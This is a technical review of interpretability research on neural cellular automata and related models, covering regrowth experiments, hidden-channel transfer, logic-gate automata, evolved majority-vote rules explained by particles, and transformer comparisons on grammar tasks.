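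Stovold and colleagues call this non-trivial because the sparse autoencoder had received only single cells. But the 17 channels include the cell's colour, and average colour alone separates a green gecko from a blue one. Plotting plain averages of the 17 channels would show how much the sparse features add. The researchers also don't report what individual features represent or what happens when they switch one off.

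The method revealed little about two other models. In a 12-channel texture model, it found 12 features, which were essentially the channels themselves. In a 24-channel model, it found only two, both of which followed colour. Stovold and colleagues think the gecko model had some spare capacity in its channels, the texture model had none, and the 24-channel model had filled its spare capacity with redundant copies of colour. That could be right, but the three models also draw different images, which might explain the different results.

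The texture shows another limit of a complete record, because the result depended on which part of it the researchers analysed. The 250 recorded steps contain about 9 million cell states, too many for persistent homology to process. A sample of 0.136% of them showed only noise. When the researchers instead sampled 12.5% of the states in a 20 × 20 window, they found two lasting loops and an enclosed void, as on the surface of a doughnut.

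### Regrowth after damage

At step 600 of another run, when the gecko was blue, Stovold and colleagues set the cells in its middle to zero. The gecko grew back whole but green, and it still changed colour at the next signal. Because each signal flips the colour, the colour stores one bit of memory, and the damage had changed that bit.

To see why, they picked points across a flat map of the grid's states, reconstructed a full grid from each, ran it for a few steps and drew an arrow to where it ended up. The gecko turned green if a disturbance pushed the grid towards the top of the map and blue if it pushed the grid towards the bottom, whatever colour the gecko had been. When signals kept arriving every 150 steps after the damage, the next one came before the grid had fully recovered, and the grid spiralled between the two colours.

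Whether this counts as healing depends on the measure. Spitznagel and Keuper define recovery as

recovery = (final score − damaged score) / (score before damage − damaged score) × 100%

If damage lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.5 and the score then rises to 0.8, recovery is 75%. The green gecko would get a perfect score for its outline but not for its colours. Neither score would include the hidden channels.

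In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) examined the hidden channels. They trained the green gecko model of 2020 three times, using different random seeds and including damage in the training. They switched off the random skipping of updates, so every cell updated at every step. In the run they traced, the picture was complete by step 60, but the full state did not settle until about step 1,000.

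Even then, all three geckos kept oscillating by amounts far too small to see. In one, the full state repeated a simple cycle. The other two apparently combined several rhythms, so their states never repeated exactly.

Kvalsund and Stovold also measured the Lyapunov exponent, λ, which describes how the gap between two nearly identical states changes with time:

gap after t steps ≈ starting gap × e^(λt)

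A positive λ means chaos, because tiny differences between two runs grow until the runs no longer resemble each other. A simple cycle gives a λ of 0, since a state pushed slightly ahead along the cycle stays ahead by the same amount. The three geckos had λ values of 0, −0.005 and −0.009, so none showed signs of chaos.

After small random disturbances, the geckos returned to their original oscillation. After large circular wounds, the picture always came back, but in two of the geckos the full state sometimes settled into a different oscillation. In the simplest gecko, the centre of the new cycle was 0.6 from the centre of the original, which was only about 0.016 across. Runs that returned to the original cycle came within 0.0009 of its centre. Training compares only the visible channels with the target, so hidden states that keep the same picture score equally well. Kvalsund and Stovold don't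 know whether grids with random skipping behave the same way.

A grid can regrow some missing parts even if its training included no damage. Some of the grids that Mordvintsev and colleagues trained only to grow a pattern did so. Training a pattern to persist probably helps because many of the earlier states in the training pool are slightly wrong, and a rule that learns to correct them also learns some repair.

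Quanta Magazine describes a butterfly that regrew a wing after a collision, although Mordvintsev had not trained it to do so. He also trained an animal to withstand damage to its eyes, and it grew a third eye as a backup. The computer scientist Sebastian Risi attributes this resilience partly to the random skipping, which forces a rule to cope with irregularities from the start. Skipping can't be the whole reason, because Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos regrew without it, although they were trained with damage.

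Masumori and colleagues studied how much of the grid takes part in a repair, using eight trained lizards of about 500 living cells each. Even in a finished lizard, the channels kept fluctuating slightly. This also happened when every cell updated at every step, so randomly skipped updates are not the cause. After damage, cells far from the wound also departed from their usual states, some only after a delay.

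The researchers then cut holes with a radius of 5 cells and drew a larger circle around each hole. Cells inside the circle updated normally, but outside it the program blocked any update that changed a cell's channels by an average of 0.01 or less. Healing was significantly worse for circles with a radius of up to 13 cells, but not for a radius of 14, which covers about 74% of the living cells. This cutoff is approximate because the researchers tested only eight lizards.

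Masumori and colleagues conclude that small fluctuations across most of the body contribute to repair. Their experiment shows that cells far from the wound matter, but it is weaker evidence about the fluctuations, because the block also stops slow, steady corrections. A channel that rises by 0.01 per step for 100 steps changes by 1 in total, which is the full range of a colour channel. Removing the fluctuations in distant cells while keeping their gradual drift would separate the two effects.

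### Hidden channels that another grid can use

Erasing cells shows what a grid can rebuild. In *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, Guichard and Nichele (2026) instead copied hidden channels from one grid into another. Their NCA classifies handwritten digits and has about 9,800 parameters. Of its 16 channels, one holds the pixel's brightness, ten hold the possible labels and five are hidden.

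They first trained the NCA from scratch on a few examples of each digit and compared it with three other networks of the same size, using 100 random seeds. The NCA reached 80% accuracy with about four examples per digit, and the others needed ten or eleven. With a single example per digit, one of the others did better than the NCA.

Guichard and Nichele caution that the networks did unequal amounts of computation. An NCA applies its weights dozens of times to each image, while two of the three comparison networks make a single pass. The third, which is the fairest comparison, also runs repeatedly but receives the whole image at every step. It needed about ten examples, so the result doesn't seem to come only from extra computation. But the NCA used a different loss from all three, and the choice of loss can matter a lot in grids that read digits.

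The transfer experiments used a "teacher" NCA trained on the full set of training digits. After the teacher ran on an image, its five hidden channels were copied into a "student" NCA at the student's first step. The student had its own weights and learned from only a few examples.

The student did far better than any of the networks without a teacher when it received the teacher's channels throughout training and testing. When it stopped receiving them halfway through training, it had to build its own hidden channels and gained only a little, reaching 80% accuracy with between three and four examples per digit instead of about four.

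The large gain is hard to interpret because the teacher was trained on every labelled digit, so its hidden channels may contain the answer in another form. Guichard and Nichele partly addressed this by training a teacher only on the digits 0 to 5, then training a student on a few examples of all ten. The student still did well, which suggests that the hidden channels represent general features such as edges and crossings. But the score covers all ten digits, including the six the teacher was trained on, so accuracy on 6 to 9 alone would be stronger evidence. An untrained teacher would also be a useful control, since even random processing of an image can produce features that help a small network.

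Guichard and Nichele also inspected the channels. Channel 12 seemed to follow edges and channel 14 seemed to follow crossings, even when the digit was half its usual size. *MetaLearnNCA* (2026) also names some channels from pictures, with labels such as "spot attention" and "negative shape matching", and describes others as chaotic. These labels are reasonable first guesses, but the transistors that followed pixel brightness looked just as convincing. Researchers should therefore also change a channel and check whether the resulting errors match its label.

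Guichard and Nichele go further and infer specialised roles from the cosine similarity between hidden channels. This measure treats each channel's values across the grid as one list. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, −1 if it is a negative multiple, and 0 if the two are at right angles. The average over all pairs of hidden channels was close to 0. From this they conclude that the NCA has eliminated redundancy and given its channels "highly specialized, non-overlapping algorithmic roles".

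The average can't support that conclusion, because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose three of the five channels are identical, a fourth is their exact negative, and the fifth is at right angles to the rest. Of the ten pairs, three have a similarity of 1, three have −1 and four have 0. The average is 0, yet four of the five channels contain the same information. The similarities of the individual pairs, which the paper also plots, are better evidence.

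Even if every pair of channels had a similarity near 0, the channels might not have distinct roles. Two lists of random noise over the 28 × 28 cells of a digit image would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, and noise has no role. On the microprocessor, pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet there were strong patterns across many transistors. A more direct test would be to set one hidden channel to zero at a time and record which digits the grid then misclassifies.

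### One weight change for many pictures

A researcher can also change the rule and leave the states alone. In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) asked what change to an NCA's weights would stretch the picture it grows. Their question came from the biologist D'Arcy Thompson, who showed in 1917 that drawing one species of fish on a grid and stretching the grid often gives the shape of a related species.

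Their NCA has 12,416 parameters. They kept these fixed and trained a small addition to each of the two weight matrices, using low-rank adaptation, a common method for adjusting large language models. In its simplest form, each addition is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For example, the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 4) give a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Only the columns and rows need training, so the two additions together require training 320 numbers, equal to 2.6% of the NCA's parameter count.

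They trained one such addition for width and another for height, using a picture of a blue fish at 25 combinations of width and height. Multiplying an addition by a larger or smaller number then stretched or squeezed the fish smoothly, including to sizes outside the training range. The same additions also resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher without further training, and left most of their internal details intact.

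The transfer works only because these NCAs share a set of weights, which Hartl and colleagues trained on 120 emojis together. Two NCAs trained separately may use their hidden channels in a different order. If channel 7 in one serves the same function as channel 12 in the other, a weight change made for the first will disrupt the second.

Hartl and colleagues then trained a separate addition to the shared weights for each of about 25,000 emojis, and looked for the directions in which these additions differed most. The first direction correlated with the width of the picture (−0.71), and the second with its height (−0.73). Adding these directions to the weights for a cowboy hat squeezed the hat as expected, which is much stronger evidence that they control width and height than the correlations alone. They also changed the brightness, so they don't affect size alone. A third direction, computed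 from emojis in one artist collection's style, added black outlines but also shrank the picture. A fourth split pictures into two side-by-side copies.

The direction for width found this way had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the one trained on the fish, although both change width. This is well above chance, since random directions among some 12,000 weights would typically have a similarity of about 0.01. But 99% of one direction, measured by squared length, is still perpendicular to the other. Low similarity therefore doesn't rule out a shared function, which is another reason to doubt that Guichard and Nichele's near-zero average shows separate roles.

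These directions let a researcher predict the effect of a weight change without rerunning the grid, so they are a small part of an explanation. But they don't show what the cells do differently to make a wider fish. Accurately reproducing an individual NCA took thousands of directions. Hartl and colleagues also looked for a direction that would enable regrowth in NCAs that lack it, but in their first attempts they found none that worked across different pictures.

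## Learned rules that can be written out exactly

A picture-growing NCA has thousands of continuous weights, so even a perfect copy of its rule is a long list of numbers. If a rule is a circuit of logic gates or a finite table, a person can write it out exactly and sometimes check every case. If trained grids were hard to explain only because their rules are messy, these rules should be easy to explain, and some of them are.

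### Training a circuit of gates

A logic gate takes two bits and outputs one. There are four possible pairs of inputs, so there are 2^4 = 16 kinds of gate, including AND, OR and XOR (which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1). In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) built an NCA from these gates. Its cells hold bits, and every cell runs the same circuit. Each gate reads from two fixed places in the layer before it, and training chooses only which kind of gate it is.

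Gradient descent can't swap an AND for an OR, because that is a jump. During training, every gate is therefore a mixture of all 16 kinds, and signals can take any value from 0 to 1. Each kind has a formula that matches its usual behaviour when both inputs are 0 or 1:

- AND: a × b
- OR: a + b − a × b
- XOR: a + b − 2 × a × b

If a and b are the chances that two independent bits are 1, each formula gives the chance that the gate outputs 1.

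Every gate has 16 trainable weights, w₁ to w₁₆. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) gives the output as

output = p₁ × f₁(a, b) + … + p₁₆ × f₁₆(a, b), where pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / (e^(w₁) + … + e^(w₁₆))

Here f₁ to f₁₆ are the 16 formulas, and the proportions p₁ to p₁₆ add up to 1. Suppose a gate is 60% AND and 40% OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the gate outputs 0.4. If a lower output would reduce the loss, gradient descent shifts weight from OR to AND.

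After training, the program hardens the circuit by keeping only the kind with the largest weight at each gate. The gate in the example becomes a pure AND and outputs 0 instead of 0.4, which changes the input to any later gate that uses it. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the discretisation gap and are still trying to reduce it, for example in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026). Such mismatches could build up in a grid, which applies its circuit repeatedly. Miotti and colleagues' hardened circuits still worked on all four of their tasks, although the researchers report that training was numerically unstable and needed a lot of tuning.

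### What the circuits reveal

The count of active gates leaves out those that just pass on one of their inputs.

| Task | Bits per cell | What training specified | Active gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 1 | The next state for all 512 neighbourhoods | 336 |
| Checkerboard, 16 × 16 | 8 | One bit per cell after 20 steps | 22 |
| Outline of a lizard, 20 × 20 | 128 | One bit per cell after 12 steps | 577 |
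| Coloured diagonal stripes, 14 × 14 | 64 | Three bits per cell after 30 steps | 465 |

The Game of Life circuit gives the correct output for all 512 possible neighbourhoods. It is exact on a grid of any size for any number of steps, by the same induction as for Wei's addition table.

An NCA with ordinary weights can come close to this without reaching it. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) trained such NCAs to add binary numbers, and every adder appeared perfect in its standard evaluation. When they tried every possible pair of inputs, they found up to 7 errors in the 65,536 sums of two 8-bit numbers. The answers were also correct only within the run lengths used in training.

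The Life circuit is exact but far from the simplest one. Using ordinary adders, a person could build the rule with 26 gates. Seventeen gates reduce the eight neighbours to a ones digit and four carries, each worth 2. The number of live neighbours is 2 or 3 when exactly one carry is 1, which takes seven more gates to check. The last two gates make the cell alive at the next step if that check succeeds and either the ones digit or the cell itself is 1.

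The learned circuit has 13 times as many gates. Miotti and colleagues published a diagram of it, but they don't say whether any of its gates count neighbours, or which ones. We understand what the circuit computes only because they chose the Game of Life as the target.

The checkerboard is more informative, since training specified only the final picture. The grid starts from random bits. After the researchers removed gates with no connection to the output, five were left. They noticed that the pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favours a direction. On a grid four times as wide and high, the same circuit produced the checkerboard in four times as many steps. We would expect this if the pattern grows from one corner, because such growth doesn't depend on where the opposite corner is. The circuit also repaired damage and tolerated random updates,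 although its training included neither.

Nobody has given a similar account of the lizard or the stripes. A cell in the lizard grid and its eight neighbours hold 9 × 128 = 1,152 bits, so trying every case is impossible, and 577 gates are too many to understand at a glance.

Miotti and colleagues suggest that the circuits grow to match the complexity of the pattern. This has some support, because the networks they started with differed much less in size than the final circuits. But they report pruning only the checkerboard circuit, which lost 17 of its 22 gates, so the other counts may include many gates that do nothing. Training also produced a 336-gate circuit for the Game of Life, which can be computed with 26. A gate count is therefore an upper limit, possibly a very loose one, on how complex a rule needs to be.

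The gates also suit some problems poorly. *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) praises their readability but notes that they restrict values to between 0 and 1 and make basic arithmetic hard to express.

### Evolving a majority vote

Older research went much further in explaining a rule that nobody had designed. In the 1990s, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das studied a ring of 149 cells, each holding 0 or 1, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*. In the density classification task, the ring must settle on all 1s if it starts with more 1s than 0s, and on all 0s otherwise. This is hard without a central counter, because each cell updates using only its own value and those of the three neighbours on each side, yet all the cells must reach the same correct answer.

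Seven cells have 2^7 = 128 possible patterns, so a rule is a table of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such tables, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. Start with 100 random tables.
2. Run each table on 100 random starting rows for at most 298 steps. Its score is the share of rows that end up entirely in the right state. A row with 148 correct cells counts as a failure.
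3. Keep the best 20 tables. Make 80 new ones by joining the first part of one good table to the last part of another, then flipping about two bits at random.
4. Repeat for 100 generations, with new rows each time.

This is a sparse global signal, since each run yields one bit and no cell has a target before the end.

The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority value in its neighbourhood, never succeeds. It quickly produces solid blocks of 0s and 1s that then stop changing.

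In 280 of 300 runs, evolution instead produced a rule that relies on a shortcut. One such rule, for example, settles on 1s unless the row contains a block of about eight 0s, which then expands and takes over. In a row of 149 cells, such a block is weak evidence that 0s are in the majority. A much longer row nearly always contains one, so accuracy falls to chance. Another 11 runs produced rules that almost always give the same answer, and the remaining nine produced rules that use a better method.

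| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evolved, expanding blocks | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Evolved, better method | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| GKL, made by hand in 1978 | 81.6% | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| Evolved later by Juillé and Pollack | 86.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

The figures for local majority and GKL come from *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield, and the others come from Crutchfield and colleagues. GKL is named after Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin, who designed it to study reliable computation. Each cell in the test rows is set by a random coin flip, so the numbers of 0s and 1s typically differ by only about a dozen. The training rows covered every proportion of 1s from none to all, and most of them were much easier.

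### Why no rule is perfect

Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule of this kind classifies rows of every length correctly. A short argument shows why.

Suppose a perfect rule exists. It must leave a ring of all 0s or all 1s unchanged. After one step, a lone 1 surrounded by 0s becomes some number k of 1s. If we add a long block of 1s elsewhere on the ring, one step can change the block only at its ends, so the number of 1s it gains or loses doesn't depend on its length.

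If k is 0, we can choose a ring where the block falls slightly short of a majority and scattered lone 1s make up the difference. One step deletes all the lone 1s. If there are enough of them to outweigh any change at the block's ends, the majority flips. The rule uses only the current row, so it goes on to give the wrong answer for the original. If k is 2 or more, the lone 1s multiply, and the majority on a similar ring flips the other way. If k is 1, a lone 1 on a ring of 0s stays a lone 1 forever, so the ring never reaches all 0s.

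The theorem covers a single fixed rule that must work at every length and finish with identical cells. It doesn't limit how close to perfect a rule can get on 149 cells, and changing the conditions can make the problem easy. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (Fukś, 1997) shows that running two simple rules one after the other always gives the right answer. Under the first, each 1 moves a cell to the right if that cell is empty, like a car in traffic. The second is a three-cell majority vote. However, something outside the grid has to count the steps and switch the rule. Rules with random updates also fall outside the theorem. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) describes one that can be made as accurate as desired, but greater accuracy makes it slower.

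### Particles

The evolved rule that scores 77.5% fits on one line if every four bits become one hexadecimal digit:

0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F

The written-out rule completely describes what every cell does. Crutchfield and colleagues say that using it to explain the majority vote is like using the physics of electrons to explain how a pocket calculator finds a square root. The individual frames of 0s and 1s don't explain the vote much better.

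They found a useful description by looking for regions where one simple pattern repeats, which they call regular domains. After about a dozen steps, a row consists almost entirely of three domains: solid 0s, solid 1s and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s. Filtering these out leaves the boundaries between them. The researchers call these boundaries particles because each kind moves at its own constant speed.

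| Domain on the left | Domain on the right | Movement of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0s | None |
| 0s | Checkerboard | 1 cell left per step |
| Checkerboard | 1s | 1 cell right per step |
| 1s | Checkerboard | 3 cells right per step |
| Checkerboard | 0s | 3 cells left per step |

The sixth combination, 0s on the left and 1s on the right, is unstable. It immediately opens into a checkerboard that grows in both directions.

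On a ring with one block of 60 zeros and one of 89 ones, the checkerboard opens at the boundary with zeros on its left and ones on its right. Its left edge moves into the zeros and its right edge into the ones, both at one cell per step. The other boundary between the blocks is stationary. The block of zeros is shorter, so the left edge reaches that boundary first, after 60 steps, and the block of zeros is gone. The collision creates a boundary with ones behind it that moves right at three cells per step, the fastest speed that a radius of 3 allows. It reaches the checkerboard's right edge 60 steps later, and the two cancel, leaving a ring of ones.

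So the automaton compares two lengths through a race. A real row has many blocks, and the results of these races combine. Suppose a stretch of 20 zeros followed by 30 ones has ones to its left and zeros to its right. The stretch then has a stationary boundary at each end, and the checkerboard's edges hit both. Each collision sends a fast boundary back, and the two fast boundaries form a new stationary boundary where they meet. From the speeds in the table, this boundary lies 20 cells to the right of where the checkerboard opened, so the stretch now has 40 ones followed by 10 zeros. The ones' lead has grown from 10 to 30, and the new boundary's position carries this result into later races against more distant blocks.

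The particles also explain why another evolved rule does worse. It uses a striped domain instead of the checkerboard, and its two edges close in on the stretch's ends at different speeds. On one row that settled into 85 ones beside 64 zeros, the faster edge cut off the ones first, and the automaton gave the wrong answer. The rule with equal speeds gave the right answer on the same row.

Two of the 128 table entries keep the checkerboard going. Crutchfield and colleagues flipped them in the rule's ancestors to test whether the pattern mattered. The checkerboard was already visible in the best rule of generation 8, but flipping the entries did not change its accuracy. In generation 17, the same change lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 54%, removing about half of the rule's advantage over guessing. A clear pattern in a grid may therefore have no function, even if a very similar rule depends on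 it. This is a good reason to test Wei's Proto-CKY with interventions aimed at the pattern itself.

### How much the particles predict

If the particles carry out the computation, a model that ignores the cells should still predict how well a rule performs. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) tested this in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*. They ran each automaton on 10,000 random rows until only domains and boundaries remained, and measured how often each boundary occurred. Their model draws a random arrangement of boundaries with those frequencies. It uses the boundaries' speeds to calculate which two will meet first, replaces them with the product of their collision, and repeats this until no boundaries are left or time runs out. The model assumes that boundaries have no width and collisions take no time.

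They compared five rules from one evolutionary run:

| Rule, in order of appearance | Accuracy of the automaton | Accuracy of the particle model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 69.2% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The largest gap is for a rule very similar to the fourth. Crutchfield and colleagues trace it to an extra domain that fades slowly and that the model leaves out. The method also worked on a second task, in which all cells must end up blinking in unison. The best rule for that task always succeeded, while the model predicted a 96% success rate. The prediction was too low because the model allows a zigzag pattern that repeats every four cells to fill the ring, which can't happen with 149 cells.

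These predictions are impressive for such a simple model, but they concern averages, so the model could still be wrong about which rows fail. A harder test would be to start it from the actual boundaries in a given row and predict the verdict for that row.

The model also skips the first dozen or so steps, where some errors occur. In one example, a row that began with 48% ones had 65 cells in black blocks (1s) and 44 in white blocks (0s) by step 8. The particles then correctly produced black, the larger side, but that was the wrong answer for the original row. An arrangement drawn at random has no original row, so it is hard to see how the model could include such errors. If it leaves them out, the near-perfect match for the fifth rule must be partly luck.

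In the microprocessor study, engineers already knew the right description of the chip. Nobody had one for the evolved rules, so finding the particles is a more encouraging result. They were easier to find because the ring has one dimension and two states, most of the domains are visible to the eye, and GKL, which behaves in much the same way, had existed since 1978. Still, the method is not limited to a single rule. According to *Particle-Based Computation*, a page of research notes last updated in 2025, particles seem to show up often when people evolve local rules for global tasks.

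### Wolfram's case against short explanations

Stephen Wolfram, who has studied cellular automata since the 1980s, doubts that trained systems usually have such descriptions. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he builds systems much simpler than neural networks and trains them by trial and error. Most are "rule arrays", grids in which each cell uses one of two simple rules at each step. Training changes one of these choices at random, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats.

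This crude method works surprisingly well. It found arrays in which a pattern started from a single black cell survives for exactly 50 steps, and arrays that compute a given function of three bits. Different runs found different solutions, and most looked like a jumble. Wolfram could also build clearly structured solutions by hand, but the search usually didn't find them.

Wolfram argues from this that even very simple programs produce an enormous variety of complex behaviour, and that training samples this variety until something "happens to work" rather than assembling a mechanism piece by piece. He compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around. In his view, much of the behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict the outcome with much less work than running every step. He concludes that we should expect no general, human-level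 account of how a trained system does its job.

Irreducibility sometimes prevents us from predicting a system's long-run behavior even when we know exactly how each step works. The learned Game of Life circuit follows a rule that takes a few sentences to state, but because the Game of Life is universal, there is no general shortcut for predicting what an arbitrary grid will eventually do.

The evolved majority rule is evidence against the broader conclusion. Like Wolfram's arrays, it came from random changes and selection, and its table looks just as patternless. Someone who had looked only at the table or the raw pictures could easily have decided that the rule just happens to work. Researchers found the short account only after they filtered out the domains. Wolfram mostly judges the arrays by how they look and doesn't prove that any of them is irreducible, so some may have a description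 that nobody has found.

The tasks also differ in how many cases a rule must handle, which may matter. A pattern that must survive for 50 steps has one starting row, and a function of three bits has eight inputs. A solution can fit so few cases without containing any general method. The majority rule was evolved on new rows in every generation, out of 2^149 possible ones, which favours methods that also work on unseen rows. Even then, most runs found the block-expanding shortcut, although that has a short explanation too.

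Wolfram does allow for exceptions, writing in the essay that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold. The particles could be one of these pockets. But if any successful explanation counts as a pocket, we can no longer use the argument to judge whether to expect one in a given trained system. The remaining claim is about how common and how useful the pockets are, which we can settle only by looking for them.

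One of Wolfram's experiments suggests that the search method matters too. For the survival task, Wolfram also tried a slow search that started from a uniform array, tested every possible single change at each step, and made the best one. It found a solution that Wolfram calls very "mechanical". On the harder task of learning a numerical function, the same search got stuck, while random changes succeeded.

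## Cellular automata and transformers trained on the same task

In Wolfram's experiments, different searches found different solutions to the same task, so different architectures may well find different solutions too. Training a cellular automaton and a transformer on the same task is a way to check how far a finding about one applies to the other.

If the two networks behave alike and also work alike inside, that would suggest that the task and its data lead very different networks to the same method, so a finding about the cellular automaton would be a reasonable first guess about the transformer. If they behave alike but work differently inside, the automaton's internals are a poor guide to the transformer's. If they behave differently, the cause could be the architecture, but it could also be size, training or the layout of the input.

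### Four transformers on the arithmetic grammar

Wei trained four transformers to judge arithmetic expressions, using strings of at most 12 tokens, the same limit as for the grammar-trained NCA. All four were perfect at those lengths. A transformer's width, d, is how many numbers it keeps for each position in the string.

| Layers | Width d | Parameters | Longer flat strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9,121 | Near chance by 50 tokens |
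| 2 | 16 | 23,057 | Near chance by 50 tokens |
| 2 | 32 | 58,401 | Near chance by 50 tokens |
| 2 | 64 | 165,953 | 100% up to 1,000 tokens |

Wei concludes that a "capability phase transition" lies between 58,000 and 166,000 parameters, and that the NCA crosses it with only 18,658. Four sizes can't establish this, and since none falls between those two, the change could be gradual. Wei doesn't say how many random seeds each size had, and in the Neural GPU experiments, changing only the seed moved the point of failure from carries of about 8 digits to carries of 112. The accuracy score may also exaggerate the jump, because it counts only which side of 50% the network's output falls on. Wei cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues arguing that such measures can make smooth improvement look sudden.

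The parameter counts suggest a more specific problem. A transformer needs some way to tell positions apart, and a common one is a table with a trained list of d numbers for each position. Wei doesn't say which method the baseline uses, but this formula gives all four totals exactly, where N is the number of layers:

1,024d + N(12d² + 13d) + 7d + 1

The middle term is the size of a standard transformer layer, and 7d + 1 is consistent with six token embeddings and an output. The remaining 1,024d is very probably a table of 1,024 positions. If so, training on strings of 12 tokens changed only the first 12 rows, and the rest kept their random starting values. In a string of 50 tokens, the last 38 positions would then use values the network had not been trained on.

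*On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, a 2020 paper, also suggests that transformers failed on longer bracket strings because of how they represent position. The three small transformers may have failed for this reason rather than because they were too small. Training with other position methods, several seeds and a few widths between 32 and 64 would test this with little compute.

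The table also distorts the comparison of sizes, since it would account for 90% of the smallest transformer's parameters. Without the untrained rows, the largest transformer has about 101,000 parameters, which is five times as many as the main NCA rather than nine times. But Wei's smallest NCA, with 1,210 parameters, was also perfect at length 500. The NCA does seem to need fewer parameters, but its layout also gives it an advantage, because every pair of tokens has its own cell.

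### An attention sink

To see how the largest transformer succeeded, Wei inspected its attention on several flat and nested expressions. Nearly all the attention from every token went to a few fixed positions near the start of the string. If the transformer worked like the NCA, each token would attend mainly to its neighbours.

Wei calls this pattern an attention sink, a term from work on large language models. A token's attention proportions must add up to 1, even when the other tokens contain no useful information for it. In that case, the attention often goes to the first few tokens. A sink is therefore often a sign that attention is having little effect.

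Wei also computed a locality score, which is the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, divided by the string's length. Attention to immediate neighbours gives a score near 0, and attention spread evenly over the string gives about 1/3. The transformer scored between 0.28 and 0.38, which rules out neighbour-to-neighbour processing. The score doesn't identify a sink, since evenly spread attention falls in the same range. On a long string, attention fixed on the first token would score about 0.5. The evidence for a sink comes from the attention maps.

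Attention moves information only from the attended position to the attending token. This conflicts with Wei's interpretation of the sink as a meeting point, where every token sends information and reads back an answer. If all tokens attend to the first three, they all receive information from those three, but the first three receive none from token 700. An error at token 700 must affect the verdict by another route, such as the small remaining attention weights or a final average over all positions.

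A final average would let the transformer count tokens, a much cruder method than parsing. A legal flat expression has no brackets and exactly one more id than operators, so token counts would expose many illegal strings. Swapping two neighbouring tokens in such an expression makes it illegal without changing the counts, so testing on these swaps would show whether the transformer relies on counting.

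Wei concludes that the transformer and the NCA reach the same length generalisation by different mechanisms. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker for the transformer. Wei compared the NCA's states with the CKY chart and disturbed them during runs, but reports neither test for the transformer. Attention maps alone can mislead, because a transformer can generalise well on bracket strings without attention patterns that reflect how the brackets match (*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, 2023). A transformer with a sink could in principle still hold something like a chart in its states.

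Wei further describes the grid's pattern as emergent and the transformer's as learned, because gradient descent "directly shapes" the transformer's weights, but it directly shapes the NCA's weights too. In both networks, the loss measures only the final verdict, not the grid's pattern or the attention map. The networks differ in that only the NCA is limited to local communication.

### The same failure on nested brackets

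The two networks are more alike in their behaviour than in their internals. Like the NCA, the largest transformer handled nesting depths of 0 and 1 but failed from depth 2 onwards. It was perfect on flat strings of 1,000 tokens but scored 0% on ((id)), which has five tokens.

Wei then retrained the transformer with more nested examples, as for the NCA. It handled pure nesting down to depth 7, compared with 10 for the NCA, but its accuracy on long flat strings fell to 74.5% at length 100, 82% at 500 and 75% at 1,000.

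The two architectures are very different, so their failure at the same depth is good evidence that the cause lies in the training data, which contained very few expressions nested two or more deep. The cause of the trade-off between length and depth is less certain. Wei attributes the trade-off to the training procedure in general, but tried only one procedure. Longer training, or examples that are both long and nested, might remove it.

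### Transformers that encode a parse tree

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found far more structure inside transformers trained on artificial grammars. They used the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. It has 12 layers, a width of 768 and roughly 85 million parameters, about 500 times as many as Wei's largest transformer. They trained it from scratch to predict the next token in strings from the grammars.

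These grammars are much harder than arithmetic. A string starts as a single root symbol, and six rounds of replacement turn each symbol into two or three symbols of the next level down. The result has up to 3^6 = 729 tokens. In the hardest grammars there are only three kinds of token, so a short stretch of the string could come from many different phrases, and a reader has to consider the whole string to know which. (The language is finite, and so technically regular, but it probably has more than 10^80 strings.)

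The transformers learned to produce and complete legal strings most of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then tested whether their internal numbers encode the parse tree, which training had never shown them. They trained a linear probe on the last layer to name, for each token, the phrase it belongs to at each level of the tree. These are the results for the hardest grammar:

| Level of the tree | Random weights | GPT-2, as published | GPT-2, relative positions | Fixed attention | DeBERTa |
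|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 71.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 49.9% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Third | 44.6% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Fourth | 59.1% | 88.4% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 84.0% |
| Just below the root | 68.6% | 85.9% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 77.5% |

A probe may compute the structure itself rather than read it from the network, so the column for random weights gives the same probe's results on an untrained network. The probe did much worse there, which means most of the structure it found in the trained network came from training. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the information about a phrase is at or next to its last token.

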